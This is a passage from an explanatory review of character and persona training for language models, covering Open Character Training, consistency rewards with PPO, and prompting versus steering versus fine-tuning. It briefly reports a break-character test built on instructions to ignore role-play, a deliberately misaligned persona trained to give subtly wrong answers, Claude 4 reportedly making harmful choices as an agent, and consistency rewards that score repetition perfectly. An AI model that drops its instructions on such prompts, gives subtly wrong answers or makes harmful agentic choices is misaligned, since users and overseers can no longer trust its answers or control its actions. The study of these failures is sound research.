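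The third step, *introspection*, uses text that the distilled model writes about itself. The model answers ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. This writing is meant to fill in details of the character that ten sentences leave open. For example, the nonchalant Llama generated the explanation that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". SFT on the resulting 12,000 texts completes the training.

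The conversations were much more varied than the biographies, and Maiya and colleagues found that including them improved the final model's writing. One pair of sarcastic models discussed watching paint dry in great detail.

### Testing whether the character is the new default

Because questionnaires predict a model's behavior poorly, Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model chose to adopt. They gave it two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge guessed the choice from the model's answer. From 25,000 such choices, they gave each trait an Elo score, the rating used to rank chess players.

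Training raised the scores of traits prescribed in the constitution and lowered those of opposite traits that it never mentioned. It also made the three models more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait scores rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example answers, so it may have readily identified traits expressed the way it would express them. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on AI judges may cause bias and circularity.

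The next test tried to break the character. The researchers added instructions such as a request to ignore role-play and answer in line with the model's "real identity". They then used a small classifier to guess which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Its F1 score combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of answers labeled with a persona that really came from it, and $R$ is the share of that persona's answers that the classifier labeled correctly. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing among 11 personas scores about 0.09.

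Personas set by a prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering with a vector held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained personas did best on average. Another test imitated a conversation that had already drifted. The original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more".

| F1 score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
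| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection therefore made a clear difference, although the full method also involves more training, and no control used the same amount of other text.

A judge also compared the coherence of the answers. The figures show how often it preferred the trained persona's.

| Compared with | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
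| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Gemma's small lead over prompting was within the margin of error. The problem with steering was often exaggeration. When a user suggested that vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic wrote in capitals and strung dozens of words together with hyphens. The trained version made a dry remark about internet research and responded to the claim.

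Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except in the misaligned persona, whose constitution asks for subtly wrong answers. But in their own results, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, both drops far larger than the margin of error. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than ten points. Even a benign character can change results that seem unrelated to it.

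### From chat to agent tasks

All of this training and testing took place in chat. In May 2026, a follow-up on LessWrong, *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, tested the same models as agents. Each model received long operating instructions and a list of tools, and had to complete a task that ended in sending an email. The classifier then predicted the persona from the body of the email. The test covered ten personas, excluding the misaligned one.

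In ordinary chat, the F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In the emails, much of the character disappeared, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. These were still well above chance and above the 0.18 to 0.26 that models reached after distillation alone, so introspection helped here too.

A commenter suggested that the models might write plain emails in any setting. The author then had the models draft the same emails without the tools and operating instructions. Most of the loss came from the agent setting, and a smaller part came from the email format. However, the classifier was trained on chat answers and may miss a persona that appears differently in an email. Restraint may also be good judgment, since few people want their assistant to be sarcastic to a client.

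Anthropic had a similar problem with values, where the lapse can't be excused as restraint. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent mainly because nearly all of its harmlessness training had been chat without tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to that training reduced the harmful choices faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests. More varied training settings may also be enough to fix a character that appears only in chat, but nobody has yet reported trying this on the open personas.

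A model may also learn to sound like a character without fully adopting the character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained models to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace and used a probe, which reads a model's activations, to estimate whether the models represented her claims as true. After training on 7,049 examples, this estimate rose by 0.17 in Llama, compared with 0.44 after the same amount of training on bad medical advice. In Qwen, the Lovelace training lowered it slightly. The Lovelace models were also less likely to defend their claims when challenged.

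### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

Open Character Training gives a model the same character in every conversation. A model that simulates patients or students instead needs to keep whichever role the prompt describes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train models to do this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They were motivated by the problem of simulated depressed patients who become cheerful after a few kind words from a therapist.

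They define three measures, all of which rely on a judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Write $J(x,y)=1$ if the judge finds the text $y$ consistent with $x$, and 0 if not. A character with the description $P$ speaks the lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$. *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the description:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P,r_t)$$

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict nothing the character said before:

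$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i,r_t)$$

Suppose the ship's doctor speaks four lines. In the second he prescribes penicillin, which his description rules out, so his prompt-to-line score is 3/4. In the first he says he was born in Bristol, and in the fourth he says Leith. His description does not mention a birthplace, so this contradiction lowers only the line-to-line score, to 2/3.

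*Q&A consistency* checks the character's beliefs with $K$ questions about the description. If $a_k$ is the correct answer to question $k$ and $\hat a_{t,k}$ the character's answer after line $t$, then

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k})$$

The model received its description again whenever it answered these questions, so it could do well by using the description even if it had strayed from the role in the conversation.

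The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations, then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using each line's prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and with KTO, which learns from lines labeled good or bad. The table gives the prompt-to-line scores.

| | Original model | SFT | KTO | PPO |
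| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO raised the scores by 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%, which closed 95%, 97% and 72% of the gap to a perfect score. But SFT did just as well in open conversation, so reinforcement learning was worth using only with students and patients. The patients still drifted a little, scoring 0.953 in conversations of 10 lines and 0.877 in conversations of 60, while the original model's score fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

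A larger model alone would not have solved the patient problem. Without special training, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.974 in open conversation but 0.639 as a patient, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.459 as a patient.

The evidence for these gains has two weaknesses. The test conversations were new but used existing personas, so they don't show how well the model would keep to an unfamiliar one. The judge that scored the results had also supplied the training reward, and it made odd mistakes. In one published example, it explained that all five of a student's remarks fitted the student's learning style, yet marked three of them as contradictions. Abdulhai and colleagues also had people rate some of the trained model's conversations, and those ratings showed improvement too.

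### When repetition counts as consistency

None of the three measures reflects whether a character says anything new. If the ship's doctor answers every question with "Leeches will see to it", he gets the best possible score, 1, on the first two measures, because each line fits his description and none contradicts another.

The published examples include a similar case. Anaís, a social work student from Chicago, spoke five lines to a chef, and nearly all of them expressed her passion for connecting people through food. Her prompt-to-line score was a perfect 1.0. The judge evaluated each line on its own, so it could not detect the repetition.

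Abdulhai and colleagues noticed the same tendency across models. In open conversation, the untrained Llama scored 0.619 and Mistral 0.955. They attribute Llama's lower scores to its much more diverse dialogue, though they judged diversity by reading the conversations rather than measuring it. Arithmetic supports their explanation, since a character that mentions more facts will look less consistent than one that makes errors at the same rate but mentions fewer. If each new fact has a 5% chance of contradicting the character's description, a line with one fact passes 95% of the time and a line with five facts only 77%.

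Diversity does not explain every low score. In one published conversation, a character who was supposed to work on sustainability at a Wisconsin brewery claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue. Among the simulated students, Llama scored 0.824 and Mistral 0.728, so diversity does not always lower the score.

Line-to-line consistency can also miss when a character stops matching its description. In two of the models, it rose over long conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell. The researchers suggest that a character that no longer fits the description can still produce lines consistent with its own earlier mistakes.

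Using such a measure as a reward makes the flaw more serious, because training reinforces whatever scores well. After PPO, an AI judge gave the model 68% for variety of strategy in open conversation, 70% as a student and 50% as a patient. There are no scores from before training, so whether PPO reduced variety is unknown. A better reward would count how many distinct lines fit the character, much as Shypula and colleagues counted distinct programs that run. It would also have to let the character change, since Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their method may penalize a patient who improves for good reason.

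### Learning a persona from a real person's speech

Another way to avoid a caricature is to train on what real people said. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) did this in *Point of Order*, using transcripts from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They fine-tuned three open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters to speak as particular judges, board members and councillors, and then used the models to simulate whole meetings. In one version, each utterance also had a tag for what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion.

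Fine-tuning made the speakers more lifelike. Without tags, the share of utterances that a classifier accepted as the intended person's rose from 26–38% to 51–58%. Picking the right speaker from the whole group was harder, and even after fine-tuning the classifier was correct for only about a quarter to a third of utterances.

The researchers measured drift by comparing this last figure in the first and final tenths of each meeting. Negative numbers mean that the speakers became harder to recognize.

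| | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Prompt only, with tags | Fine-tuned, with tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

Merrill and Srivastava conclude that fine-tuning generally reduces drift. That conclusion is fair for GPT-OSS and Qwen, but Llama drifted slightly more after fine-tuning, and several of these differences are no larger than their margins of error.

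The design also limits what the study can show about long conversations. The software cut the history to the last 1,024 tokens before every turn, so the models saw at most a few minutes of the meeting, along with a fresh copy of the persona. The persona therefore had little chance to fade over a long context, as personas did in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments. A test without the system prompt is more useful for judging durability. Models that had only been prompted often reverted to generic summaries, while the fine-tuned ones depended on the prompt much less.

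### What a stronger character may cost

A stronger character could make a model's answers more alike, or make the model worse at playing other characters. None of the training experiments described so far in this section measured both effects. Maiya and colleagues did not sample repeated answers to the same prompt, and they did not ask the sarcastic model to play a different character, such as a kind nurse. Abdulhai and colleagues varied the role but did not measure diversity.

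The break-character test counts some loss of steerability as success. A model trained to be sarcastic scores well if it stays sarcastic when told to drop the act. The researchers would say it obeyed, because sarcasm is now its natural manner. But a model that no longer follows such instructions would get the same score. Asking directly for a sincere answer would distinguish the two.

Dierking and colleagues come closest to measuring both drawbacks, since they tested a model's default behavior and its steerability together. In their DPO runs, a strong KL penalty (β = 2) preserved most of the steerability, while a weak one (β = 0.05) did not. Maiya and colleagues used β = 0.1 plus a per-token KL penalty. The two studies' models and data differ too much to predict whether Maiya and colleagues' models also lost steerability, but the loss is plausible enough to test for.

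Training for correct answers can also weaken role-play. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model's accuracy depend less on the persona in the prompt, which is good for mathematics but can make the model worse at playing a character. Mixing many personas into the training improved the stability of mathematics scores across personas by 21.2% and the score on a role-play benchmark by 11.4%, compared with ordinary RLVR. The trade-off between stability and expressiveness therefore depends partly on the training data.

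The default Assistant is itself a strong character that makes other roles harder for a model to play. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that models struggle to play a six-year-old or a weak student because they fall back into the Assistant's articulate, knowledgeable manner. Lu and colleagues' steering experiments are consistent with this: moving a model slightly away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on other roles fully.

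### Prompting, steering or training

Prompting is often the strongest method while the prompt is active. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared ways of giving models personality traits and found that prompts did best on a personality questionnaire, followed by vectors added at a few middle layers. Neuroticism and agreeableness were hard to control even with strong prompts, perhaps because post-training pushes models firmly towards calm and kindness.

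Training a model to imitate the effect of a prompt does not always work as well as the prompt itself. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models to make cautious choices and recorded how often they took the option that a person with a fixed dislike of risk would choose. The last column shows results for the most successful of several constitutions, so it somewhat overstates how well training works.

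| | Untrained model | Teacher with the constitution in its prompt | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% |

The same training recipe reproduced nearly all of the prompt's effect in one model and less than a third of it in the other two. On a fourth model, Gemma-4-31B, the trained version surpassed its teacher. Constitutions that stated what the character is like worked best on all four models.

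The methods rank differently when a persona has to last. A prompted role can fade within a few rounds of ordinary requests, and it disappears if the software leaves out the prompt. Reminders help only briefly. Steering acts on every token, so it does not depend on the model continuing to follow an instruction, but its effectiveness varies with the model and the strength of the steering vector. A trained character needs no reminders and best withstands attempts to break it. It is weakest in settings unlike its training, such as agent tasks.

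Prompting requires little beyond extra tokens in each request. Finding a steering vector takes some hours of computing and requires access to the model's activations. Training takes the most computing. For each type of role, Abdulhai and colleagues spent two to three days on two high-end processors to generate and score the conversations, and another ten hours on three to five of them for PPO. Maiya and colleagues needed a separate round of training for each of their 33 combinations of model and persona. After training, however, the character adds nothing to the prompt's length.

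Side effects are also hardest to foresee with training. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested character-trained models on other characters' constitutions as well as their own. Most had acquired the intended values, but the training also had side effects. The paper also found that prompting for a character can change a model's values in different ways from training, so a developer who tries out a character with a prompt cannot assume that the trained version will behave the same way. A developer can delete a bad prompt, but removing an unwanted side effect of training requires going back to an earlier copy of the model or training again.

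For a single role such as the ship's doctor, a prompt with specific reminders is usually sensible. Training makes more sense for a company whose assistant must keep the same character across millions of conversations, as long as the company tests that character with tools as well as in chat and checks how varied the assistant's responses still are.
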